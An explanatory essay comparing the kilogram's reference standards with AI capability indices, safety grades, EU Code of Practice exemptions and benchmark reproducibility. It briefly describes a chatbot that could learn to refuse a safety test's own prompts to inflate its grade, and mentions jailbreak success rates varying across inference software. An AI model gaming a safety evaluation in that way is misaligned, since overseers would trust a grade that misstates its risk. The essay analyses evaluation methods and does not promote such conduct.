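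The metal cylinders no longer define the kilogram, but they are also still needed because the correction would be meaningless without them. Comparing the results from 2019 with those from 2024 requires a reference that stays stable in between, and BIPM's platinum-iridium standards are more stable than the experiments. Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty in the stability of BIPM's mass unit at 5 micrograms for 2019 to 2025.

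For users, the correction is mostly paperwork. NIST's *2100 Lab Metrology Info Hour*, a notice for American calibration laboratories, advises those working at the highest accuracy to recalibrate their standards or adjust their reported values. Laboratories further down the calibration chain can keep their values and include the difference in their uncertainty. A cylinder certified at exactly one kilogram in 2019 is now 12 micrograms lighter on the corrected scale, even if the cylinder itself has not changed.

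The CCM will drop the consensus value once the experiments meet several criteria. At least five must have standard uncertainties of 40 micrograms or less on a kilogram, agree with the reference value, and give consistent results in two successive comparisons. At least three of these must have uncertainties of 20 micrograms or less, and the set must include both methods. The consensus value must also lie within 5 micrograms of the latest reference value.

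The experiments are now close to meeting these conditions. In 2024, only three, those of NIST, NRC and PTB, had uncertainties of 20 micrograms or less. The NRC result was 20.2 micrograms from the reference value. A common cut-off for agreement is twice the standard uncertainty of that difference, which is 19.8 micrograms. If the CCM applies this cut-off, the NRC result narrowly fails, leaving two experiments when the rule requires three. Japan's sphere could not replace it, because its uncertainty was 21 micrograms.

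### Who has the means?

Ten institutes took part in the 2024 round: BIPM and the institutes of Canada, China, France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Taiwan, Türkiye and the United States. Entry required only modest precision. An experiment qualified if its standard uncertainty was below 200 micrograms and its operators had published a peer-reviewed description with supporting evidence. NRC, NIST and PTB together accounted for about three-quarters of the weight in the reference value.

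Some of the ten relied on more than the written definition. Taiwan's institute measured only the surface layer of its sphere and relied on PTB for the volume, atomic mass and crystal spacing. Its result did not count towards the reference value because Taiwan is not a member state of BIPM. Canada's balance came from Britain's NPL, which shipped it in 2009, and NRC then modified it.

The cost and skill required limit how many laboratories can reproduce a kilogram. Stock, Davidson and Fang note that the designers of the present Kibble balances aimed for the lowest possible uncertainty and gave little thought to ease of use. BIPM's balance is about two metres tall. A laboratory also needs an accurate gravity meter, voltage and resistance standards that work at very low temperatures, and people who can operate the equipment.

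NIST is developing simpler instruments. *Design of an enhanced mechanism for a new Kibble balance* (Keck, Seifert and colleagues, 2022) describes a project to fit a balance and both quantum electrical standards into one room of four by five metres. The balance is meant for masses of 10 to 200 grams, with a target uncertainty of 2 parts in 100 million at 100 grams, and NIST intends to make the hardware and software designs open. A smaller instrument already fits on a table, but *The Performance of the KIBB-g1 Tabletop Kibble Balance at NIST* (2019) gives its target uncertainty as a few parts in a million, roughly a hundred times that of the best national balances.

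Coarser instruments could still be useful for very small masses. Tracing a milligram back to a kilogram standard takes many steps and leaves an uncertainty of around 0.1 per cent, which matters in drug research. A small Kibble balance could measure the milligram directly, with less uncertainty.

Most countries have no such experiment and still get their kilogram by having BIPM calibrate a piece of metal. So "anyone" currently means about ten institutes, and even they defer to a shared average when they calibrate weights for others. The important change is that the kilogram no longer depends on the survival of one object. NRC, NIST and PTB could each make a new kilogram from the definition if a fire destroyed everything in the vault at Sèvres. Judging by the 2024 round, their kilograms would agree to within about 28 micrograms.

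## Which AI scales and thresholds rest on a chosen model?

Unlike the redefined kilogram, the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on particular models. GPT-5 marks 150 on the scale, and if OpenAI deleted it, nobody could run a new benchmark on it. Some safety grades and legal exemptions also depend on particular models. How much this matters depends on whether people use the result to rank models or to decide what a developer must do.

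### Two models and a ruler

The index combines results from 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch AI borrows a technique from educational testing, which puts students who sat different exams on a common scale. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Together these predict the model's score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

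A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But when a model's capability increases from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML.

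The formula leaves the scale itself open. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would give the same predictions, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, solved this by fixing the difficulty of one benchmark, a set of common-sense puzzles called WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. For the public index, Epoch AI uses its two anchor models instead. After each fit, it shifts and stretches the raw capabilities so that the anchors land on 130 and 150 again:

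index = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

The kilogram needed only one anchor because everyone agrees on what zero mass is. A capability scale has no natural zero, so it needs two anchors, just as the Celsius scale once used the freezing and boiling points of water.

Here is an invented example of what happens when Epoch AI fits the data again:

| Model | Raw capability, first fit | Index | Raw capability, second fit | Index |
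|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 130 | 1.0 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 150 | 2.1 | 150 |
| Third model | 3.0 | 170 | 3.0 | 166.4 |

In the second fit, the third model's score is 130 + 20 × 2.0/1.1 = 166.4. The third model and its raw capability are unchanged. Only the estimate for GPT-5 has moved, but GPT-5 has "no uncertainty" and its score must stay at 150, so the third model's score changes instead. Before 2019, the kilogram's definition had the same effect when the IPK and its copies diverged. If a regulator required extra testing for any model scoring above 168, the third model would have needed it before the second fit but not afterwards.

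Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, and an anchor's estimate might move, partly because a single number does not fully describe any model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their framework predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If Epoch AI added several coding benchmarks, its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet might rise. Raising that estimate from 1.0 to 1.1 in the first fit above would put the third model at 172.2.

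The effect grows with distance from the anchors. The score of a model halfway between them, with a raw capability of 1.5, would have moved only from 140 to 139.1 in the second fit. But every model more capable than GPT-5 lies outside the range between the anchors, and those models concern regulators most.

Scores also depend on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. In the 2025 paper, the June 2024 version has a raw capability of 1.81 and the October 2024 version has 1.97, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting. The paper estimates that the best models gain about 0.55 a year. On those figures, a model one year of progress ahead of GPT-5 would score about 163 with the June version as the anchor and 166 with the October version.

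Shifting or stretching the scale does not change the order of the models, so the index is well suited to ranking models from a single fit. It is less suited to setting a fixed legal cut-off or comparing scores published in different years.

### The bend in Anthropic's trend

Anthropic adapted the index when deciding whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model crosses this threshold if it would compress two years of AI progress into one.

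Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a version of the index built from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the public and internal data, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not comparable with the public index's.

Anthropic plotted its successive best models by date, chose one as a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean progress had continued at the same pace. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models served as the breakpoint.

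This ratio avoids the problem with the anchors, because stretching the scale by 10 per cent would steepen both lines by 10 per cent and leave the ratio unchanged. It does depend on the breakpoint and the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic calls its greatest source of uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview's capability precisely.

Anthropic intended the ratio as a way to rule out a problem. If progress had not sped up at all, AI could not have been speeding it up, and the company could have stopped there. Since progress had sped up, Anthropic had to find out why. It gave several reasons for thinking that AI was not responsible:

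- In interviews, the people involved attributed the gains to human research, with little help from the AI models of the time.
- The ratio measured the work that went into Mythos Preview, whereas the threshold was about what Mythos Preview would do for later models.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that improvement, partly because research also needs computing power.
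- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

The interviews are the most direct evidence here, and also, as Anthropic admits, the part it can least substantiate in public.

The decision rested mainly on judgement rather than measurement. Anthropic's staff had been using the model every day, and the officer responsible for the policy judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The company's automated research tasks no longer helped, because recent models exceeded the levels once used to rule out a dangerous capability.

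The ratio also has a reference that can move. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year for several years and then 30 points a year. With the breakpoint at the change, the ratio is 2. If the company moves the breakpoint forward with each release, for example by always using the last three models, the earlier line covers more and more of the fast period. The ratio then falls towards 1, even though the models still gain 30 points a year.

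Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026, handled this better by keeping the old trend line through Opus 4.6 and extending it. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above that line. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, which is roughly five months of progress at the earlier rate. In June, Anthropic judged that the capabilities of its next large model, Claude Mythos 5, followed the expected trend. That is less reassuring if the expected trend already includes the jump to Mythos Preview.

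The index still appears to be part of Anthropic's assessments. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for the company's November 2026 models, has a section on it. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides marginal cases by feel.

The review also disputes the company's decision that the new models had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also recently estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. These findings are compatible, because AI could double the pace of research long before it could do all of it. Applying a threshold set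 at a doubling requires a good estimate of that factor, which a model's position on a capability index does not provide.

### Graded against two small models

The AILuminate benchmark gives chatbots a safety grade. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tests each system with 12,000 private prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and suicide. Other AI models then decide which of the responses break the benchmark's rules. The grade depends mainly on how a system's rate of violations compares with that of a reference system:

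| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 per cent of all responses |

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes the reference as a composite of the two models that perform best on the benchmark among publicly downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

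Relative grading has the advantage of cancelling out errors that affect every system equally. If the AI judges flag 20 per cent too many responses from every system, the reference's rate rises by the same proportion as the others and the ratios stay the same. The Excellent grade depends on an absolute rate, so the same error can change it.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to decide when to update the reference, and an update can change the grade of a chatbot that has not itself changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot breaks the rules in 2.4 per cent of its responses and the reference does so in 2 per cent. The ratio is 1.2 and the chatbot gets a Good. If MLCommons later adopts safer small models with a combined rate of 1.2 per cent, the ratio becomes 2 and the grade drops to Fair. With a reference at 0.7 per cent, the ratio would be 3.4 and the grade Poor.

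If the prompts and judges stay the same and the old models remain eligible, an update can lower grades but not raise them, because the best two models in a larger group are never worse than the best two in the original group. A company with a Good therefore risks a lower grade at each update, and a buyer who sees a grade fall cannot tell from the grade alone whether the chatbot got worse or the competition got better.

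The drop could be abrupt. MLCommons rated Gemma 2 9B, a small downloadable model from Google, Very Good, which means that it violated the rules less than half as often as the reference. If Gemma was one of the two reference models and the composite is a simple average, its violation rate must have been less than a third of the other model's. Replacing the other model with one as safe as Gemma would more than halve the reference rate, and a chatbot that had exactly matched the old reference would fall from Good to Fair.

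If MLCommons leaves the reference unchanged, the thresholds for each grade will stay the same but the meaning of the grades will change over time. MLCommons describes a Good as a competitive level of safety "given the present state of the art", which for version 1.0 means 2024, since the systems it graded include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A chatbot that earns a Good against the same reference in 2027 would be competitive with small models three years older. A fixed reference helps buyers who only want to know whether chatbots are getting safer, because grades from different years remain comparable, but it misleads buyers who are choosing between current products.

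Frequent updates would also narrow the gap between the top grades. If the reference gave violating responses to 0.2 per cent of prompts, a Very Good would require a rate below 0.1 per cent, which already earns an Excellent, so nobody could receive a Very Good. Chance would also matter more, because a rate of 0.2 per cent produces only about 24 violating responses to 12,000 prompts, and random variation would typically change that number by about five. MLCommons already warns that the results are substantially uncertain because of the choice of prompts, mistakes by the judges, and chatbots that respond differently to the same prompt.

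### The most advanced models, whichever they are

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 3(64), a model has these capabilities if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition names no model, test or date, so the reference changes when more advanced models appear, without anybody updating it.

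Suppose a model that matched the best available in July 2025 is ordinary by the end of 2026. If "most advanced" means the most advanced today, the model no longer meets the definition, even though it can still do any harm it could do in 2025. If the phrase refers to some earlier date, the model still qualifies, along with a growing number of others. The Act also has a firmer trigger, which presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation.

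One argument for a moving reference is that if dozens of models can already do something, one more may add little risk, so a regulator with limited staff could reasonably concentrate on new capabilities. But a model that can help an amateur make a weapon remains dangerous even when better models exist.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with these duties. Independent experts prepared the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission has confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

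*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) bases some duties, but not all, on comparison with reference models. For risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, it requires developers to set measurable capability tiers in advance, including at least one that their model has not reached.

Developers must normally protect a model against theft, but not if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it also lets a rival end a developer's security duties by releasing a better model for download.

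### Safe by comparison

The Code also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Developers make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. Appendix 2.1 sets the conditions for the reference model:

- It was on the market before the Code came out, or it has completed the full process of risk assessment and mitigation. In the second case, its developer must have judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models.
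- The developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Appendix 2.2 then sets the conditions for the new model:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. These can be light-weight tests, but they must be at least state of the art. The developer may ignore small increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
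- No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in the risk.

The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

If a model passes, the developer does not have to arrange for independent experts to evaluate it for that risk, give outside evaluators free access after release to look for problems, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office that the Code otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models. The developer must still do its own assessment of the model and explain to the AI Office why the comparison holds.

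The benchmark condition is weaker when a test is close to saturation. If two models both score 98 per cent, the newer one passes, although it may be far more capable on problems outside the test. Requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks helps only if some are hard enough, and Anthropic found few that were for Mythos Preview. The third condition could still catch the difference, but only if the developer knows about it.

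Developers already reason this way under their own policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low risk from misalignment, and that it shows no new worrying properties related to misalignment. Comparison is a sensible shortcut because repeating every test on a slightly different model would often waste effort, but its value depends on how well someone examined the reference model.

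### Can one exemption lead to another?

Suppose independent experts have evaluated model A. Model B passes the comparison with A, so nobody outside the company evaluates it for that risk. The company then develops model C and wants to compare it with B.

The Code does not clearly settle whether B can serve as a safe reference. Since B came out after the Code, it qualifies only if it has completed the full process of assessment and mitigation. The end of Appendix 2.2 suggests that it has not. If A loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference for B or to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process. On this reading, B still has parts to complete and cannot be a reference.

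The company could answer that it has done everything the process requires for B. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluation unless a model is similarly safe or safer, so B did not need it. The company has judged B's risks acceptable and given the AI Office its report.

The stricter reading is probably better. Under the Code, developers should interpret its provisions in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a chain of exemptions would work against that purpose. But some of the text supports the looser reading, which a developer may have a commercial reason to prefer.

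Small differences can add up in a chain of comparisons. Suppose a company treats one percentage point on a benchmark as negligible, and model A scores 60 per cent, B 61 and C 62. If this continues, the tenth model after A scores 70, although each model's score differed negligibly from the one before. Random errors of about a point per step would partly cancel, typically leaving a difference of about three points after ten steps. But the differences are unlikely to cancel when companies are trying to make each model more capable than the last. The errors in BIPM's working standards also failed to cancel, because the standards all drifted in the same direction.

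The Code contains some safeguards. A company that noticed the ten-point rise would have reasonable grounds to suspect a higher risk, and the safety margin should cover some of the smaller steps. But the benchmark condition compares a model only with its immediate reference. The six-month deadline might also repeat along the chain. If A lost its status, the company would have six months to deal with B, and the deadline for C might start only once B lost its status.

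The looser reading would also prolong the exemption for older models. A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a safe reference without having gone through the Code's process. This exemption should matter less as capabilities improve, because fewer new models will score as low as those from early 2025. But with chaining, a company could start from one of these older models and work upwards in small steps without an independent expert having evaluated any model in the chain.

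The AI Office could prevent this by requiring that independent experts have evaluated every reference model released since the Code, and by ending the special treatment of older ones. The company would then have to keep A in working order and compare C directly with it, as BIPM eventually did when it took the IPK out of its safe to check the working standards.

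## Does a frozen model or test set keep measuring the same thing?

Keeping an old model working should be easier than looking after a metal cylinder. A language model is a file of numbers, its weights, and a computer can copy the file without changing any of them. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash, a short code that would almost certainly differ if a single bit had changed. Two laboratories can compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same model. No balance could show that two kilogram cylinders had exactly the same mass, and BIPM changed the mass of its cylinders slightly every time it washed them.

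A frozen model produces answers only when someone runs it, whereas a cylinder has a mass even if nobody weighs it. The model's answers depend on the software, the hardware and sometimes how many other people are using the same machine.

### Same weights, different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible token. A setting called "temperature" controls how randomly the software chooses among them. Evaluators often set it to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same answer.

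In practice, a frozen model often gives different answers to the same question, because computers round numbers and the order of addition then affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, so they get slightly different probabilities for the next word. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91, while another gave "have" 46.65 and "know" 46.64. The two answers differed from that word on.

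To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). They first used BF16, a common number format that keeps two or three significant digits. Across the 12 set-ups, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy was 9 percentage points on a 30-question mathematics competition, or nearly three questions, and about 1 point on a set of 500 questions. With 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, the variation on the competition disappeared, but the runs took twice the memory and time.

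Batch size can change a model's answers even when a laboratory keeps its settings fixed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a busy server groups more requests together, which changes how the software splits up its sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3 235B at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, it got the same answer all 1,000 times, though more slowly.

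Laboratories can now use a ready-made deterministic mode in SGLang, a popular program for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes it. But Thinking Machines Lab warns that a different chip or software version may still change the result. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that needs less computation because it redoes only nearly tied token choices in higher precision, but the fix stopped helping once the batch reached eight requests. Repeating a 2026 evaluation exactly in 2036 would probably require keeping the chips and the software as well as the weights.

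Most evaluations don't need to be exact. If rounding raises some scores and lowers others, a laboratory can run the test many times and average the results. When Yuan and colleagues did this with 64 randomly sampled runs per set-up, the 9-point standard deviation fell to about 0.4.

### Settings that nobody reported

Averaging doesn't help when the software pushes every answer in the same direction. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on four benchmarks with six programs. They kept the weights, prompts, number format and chip the same and processed one request at a time. One small reasoning model scored 78.5 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9 per cent with Ollama.

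Most of this 16.6-point gap came from two of Ollama's default settings. One added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and the other penalised the model for repeating itself, which is a handicap in mathematics. Removing the marker raised the score by about 7 points, and removing the penalty by about 12. Other gaps were much smaller. A larger model's scores on the same problems differed by less than a tenth of a point, and the choice of program rarely changed the ranking of the five models.

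These settings are easy to correct once someone knows about them, but few researchers report them. Of 2,257 recent papers that ran open models and released no code, only 36 per cent named the program used to run them. Pape and colleagues also found smaller differences that remained after they matched the settings, and no program was consistently best. So a file of weights has no obvious "true" score unless its users also agree on the software.

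Safety results also vary between programs. The success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) on the small reasoning model differed by 8.9 percentage points. This could affect the AILuminate grades, which compare chatbots with two small downloadable models. The invented chatbot from the last section broke the rules in 2.4 per cent of its responses and got a Good because the reference did so in 2 per cent. If MLCommons moved the reference models to another program and their rate fell to 1.5 per cent, the chatbot's rate would go from 1.2 to 1.6 times theirs and its grade would drop to Fair.

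### Renting somebody else's copy

Large open models need expensive hardware, so many evaluators pay a hosting company to run them. The host may quantise the weights, which means storing each number with fewer digits to save memory. The quantised file has a different hash, but evaluators can't check it because they never see the file.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies the host as the biggest source of variation in the scores of open models. When Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, scores ranged from around 80 per cent at two hosts to below 40 at two others, according to the news site The Decoder. These scores reflect the hosts' reliability as well as the quality of the model's answers, because the test counted failed requests as wrong, and several hosts returned error messages or cut the model off mid-answer. Epoch AI normally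 fixes such failures before publishing scores.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes a $7.20 audit of how often hosts serve the wrong model altogether. The audit identifies models by their habitual answers. Asked to name a smell, for example, one model may keep answering "petrichor" where most others answer "lavender". Parikh recorded the one-word answers of 94 models and then put the same 96 questions to 96 hosted copies of 13 open models.

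Ninety-two of the copies matched the model they were supposed to be. One host was selling Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and the copy identified itself as Gemma. Substitution therefore seems rare, but smaller differences are more common. Twenty-two copies, including the four mismatches, answered differently from other hosts' copies of the same model. Some of these differences came from settings. Of 15 hosted copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before almost every answer, three never did, and one did so 38 per cent of the time.

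An evaluator who has a model's weights can run a copy and compare its output with a host's. *DiFR* (2025) did this for five hosts of a small Llama model, using 2,000 prompts, and found that some were much further from its reference set-up than others. It treats a large distance as a sign that the host uses a different specification, not necessarily a worse one. This is much like comparing a working standard with the IPK, except that someone first has to decide how to run the reference copy.

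### When the company keeps the only copy

Nobody outside the company can make this comparison for a closed model. The company can change the weights without changing the model's name, or keep the weights and change the instructions that go with them. Parikh found that a one-line question to xAI's Grok 4.7 used 1,247 tokens of input, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, so someone, possibly xAI or the service that passed on the request, was adding over a thousand tokens of hidden text. Whoever added it can change the model's answers without changing the weights.

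Companies also change which settings evaluators can control. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, so an evaluation procedure that begins "set the temperature to zero" no longer works with that version.

The IPK defined the kilogram for 130 years, but companies withdraw their models much sooner. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sets the 130 point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on its own platforms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5, which sets the 150 point, on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release.

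Epoch AI can keep computing the index because it still has both models' old results and can include them each time it refits the scale. But it won't easily be able to run either model on new benchmarks. Each anchor's position will depend on an ageing set of tests, and new benchmarks will connect to the anchors only through other models with results on both old and new tests. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again. Until then, the anchor's weights will stay unchanged, but only Anthropic will be able to use them.

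The problem is worse when the withdrawn model is a grader. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for chatbots, one version of GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers and also judges whether another model's answers are better. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists this version, gpt-4-1106-preview, twice, with shutdown dates in March and October 2026, both now past. The baseline answers survive because the benchmark's makers saved them. But nobody can save the grader's judgements of new answers in advance, because those answers don't exist yet.

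If a new grader marks the old answers again, we can see how closely it agrees with the original grader on those answers, but not how the original would have judged newer models, which may write quite differently. Epoch AI notes that changing the grader can have a sizeable effect on a benchmark's scores. The research organisation RAND lists bias and low robustness among the known weaknesses of AI graders.

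### Answers that leak

A test set is easier to preserve than a model because a list of questions needs no special hardware. The questions can stay unchanged for decades, but some models will have seen more of them in training than others.

Because of contamination, some will already have seen the questions in training. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, point out that OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in the training set. If a model would really get a share p of the questions right, and it has memorised the answers to a share c, its score will be about

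c + (1 − c)p.

With p at 56 per cent and c at 10 per cent, the score is 60.4 per cent. A developer that requires extra safeguards at 60 per cent would then apply them to a model that didn't need them. That mistake is fairly harmless, but an inflated score is more dangerous when a high score earns an exemption. If a chatbot's training data included the prompts from a safety test, it could learn to refuse exactly those prompts and score better than it should. Contamination of a safe reference model would also be dangerous, because an inflated reference score would let a more capable new model pass the comparison.

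Contamination can also happen during the test. Epoch AI warns that AI agents with web access sometimes find the original dataset, or a website that has copied part of it. A frozen model could therefore score higher on a frozen test next year only because somebody had posted the answers.

It is hard to measure how much contamination inflates scores in general, but *How far behind are open models* offers a clue. It found that the measured lag of open models behind closed ones was almost half as large on public tests as on private tests. Developers of open models may have trained more heavily on public tests or similar questions. But poor hosting could also explain the difference, because private testers often use outside hosts for open models.

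### From 8 to 74 per cent in 22 months

A benchmark can saturate even if none of its questions leak. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes MMLU, once the standard test of professional knowledge, as effectively solved by the best models. It cites advice from Ofir Press, a co-creator of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1 and 10 per cent on a new benchmark, to leave room for improvement.

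Humanity's Last Exam met this standard. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from experts in many fields. Phan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test, reported that the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools.

Suppose a regulator had decided in early 2025 that any model scoring at least 50 per cent on this exam needed extra safety tests. The threshold was six times the best score at the time, so it would have applied to no model. Today it would apply to the leading models, and whether that is a problem depends on why the regulator chose it. If a model that can answer half of these questions is dangerous, it is still dangerous when several models can do it, and the threshold is working. If the regulator wanted to pick out exceptional models, the threshold no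 longer does that, although the wording of the rule would be the same for either purpose.

The rule would also have to specify whether models may use tools. The 2025 scores came from models without tools, so part of the rise may come from web searches and calculators rather than the models themselves.

FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on it in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

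The regulator may need to change its 50 per cent threshold for the new version. For example, if 20 per cent of the 2,500 original answers were wrong and a good model never matched them, a model that scored 50 per cent would have got 1,250 of the 2,000 sound questions right, or 62.5 per cent. The equivalent threshold would be 62.5 per cent if the refined version contained only sound questions of the same average difficulty, but lower if its makers had also removed the easier questions. The regulator could find the equivalent threshold only by running the same models on both versions.

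Epoch AI sensibly lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics problems, as separate benchmarks in its index, so readers cannot mistake a change in the questions for a change in the models.

A test can also change because part of it won't run. When OpenAI evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 334 of those 477, its score would be 70 per cent. On all 500, its score could have been anything from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent.

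### Locking the questions away

The makers of a benchmark can keep their questions secret, much as BIPM kept the IPK in its vault. MLCommons does this with its prompts. Secrecy makes the questions less likely to end up in training data and makes it harder for developers to tune their models to them. Even when the questions are public, Epoch AI makes visitors pass a check that they are human before they can read its records of models' answers, so that automated programs don't collect them for training.

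Unlike the kilogram cylinder, a secret test may be exposed to the company being tested each time an evaluator runs it on that company's servers. To test a closed model, the evaluator has to send the company the questions and rely on its promise not to keep them. For an open model, the evaluator can instead use an outside host that promises to store nothing. Epoch AI says that developers' services often have weaker data security than such hosts. But the developer's service is also the natural reference for how the model should perform, so protecting the questions can mean testing a worse copy of the model.

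Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. FutureHouse could check the chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read them. Nobody outside MLCommons and its partners can check the private prompts this way, and a wrong answer in a private test might survive for years. The owner could publish a hash of its question file and later prove that it had not altered the questions, but this wouldn't show that the official answers were right.

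Outsiders must also trust the test's owner about who has seen it or has an interest in it. In early 2025 critics faulted Epoch AI for disclosing that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath only after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know of OpenAI's involvement until then, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Most private tests have no safeguard like the one at Sèvres, where opening the vault required three keys held by three different people.

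Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation framework should expire unless someone checks that it still measures what it was meant to. Such a check would be especially useful for secret tests, because a reviewer with access could look for leaks and mistakes.

### Which kind of drift?

| What happens | Kind of drift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, batch size or software changes a model's answers | Copy drift | The weights stay the same, but the running copies differ |
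| A host quantises the weights or serves another model | Copy drift | The original file still exists for comparison |
| A company changes a model behind the same name | Anchor drift | The reference itself is different |
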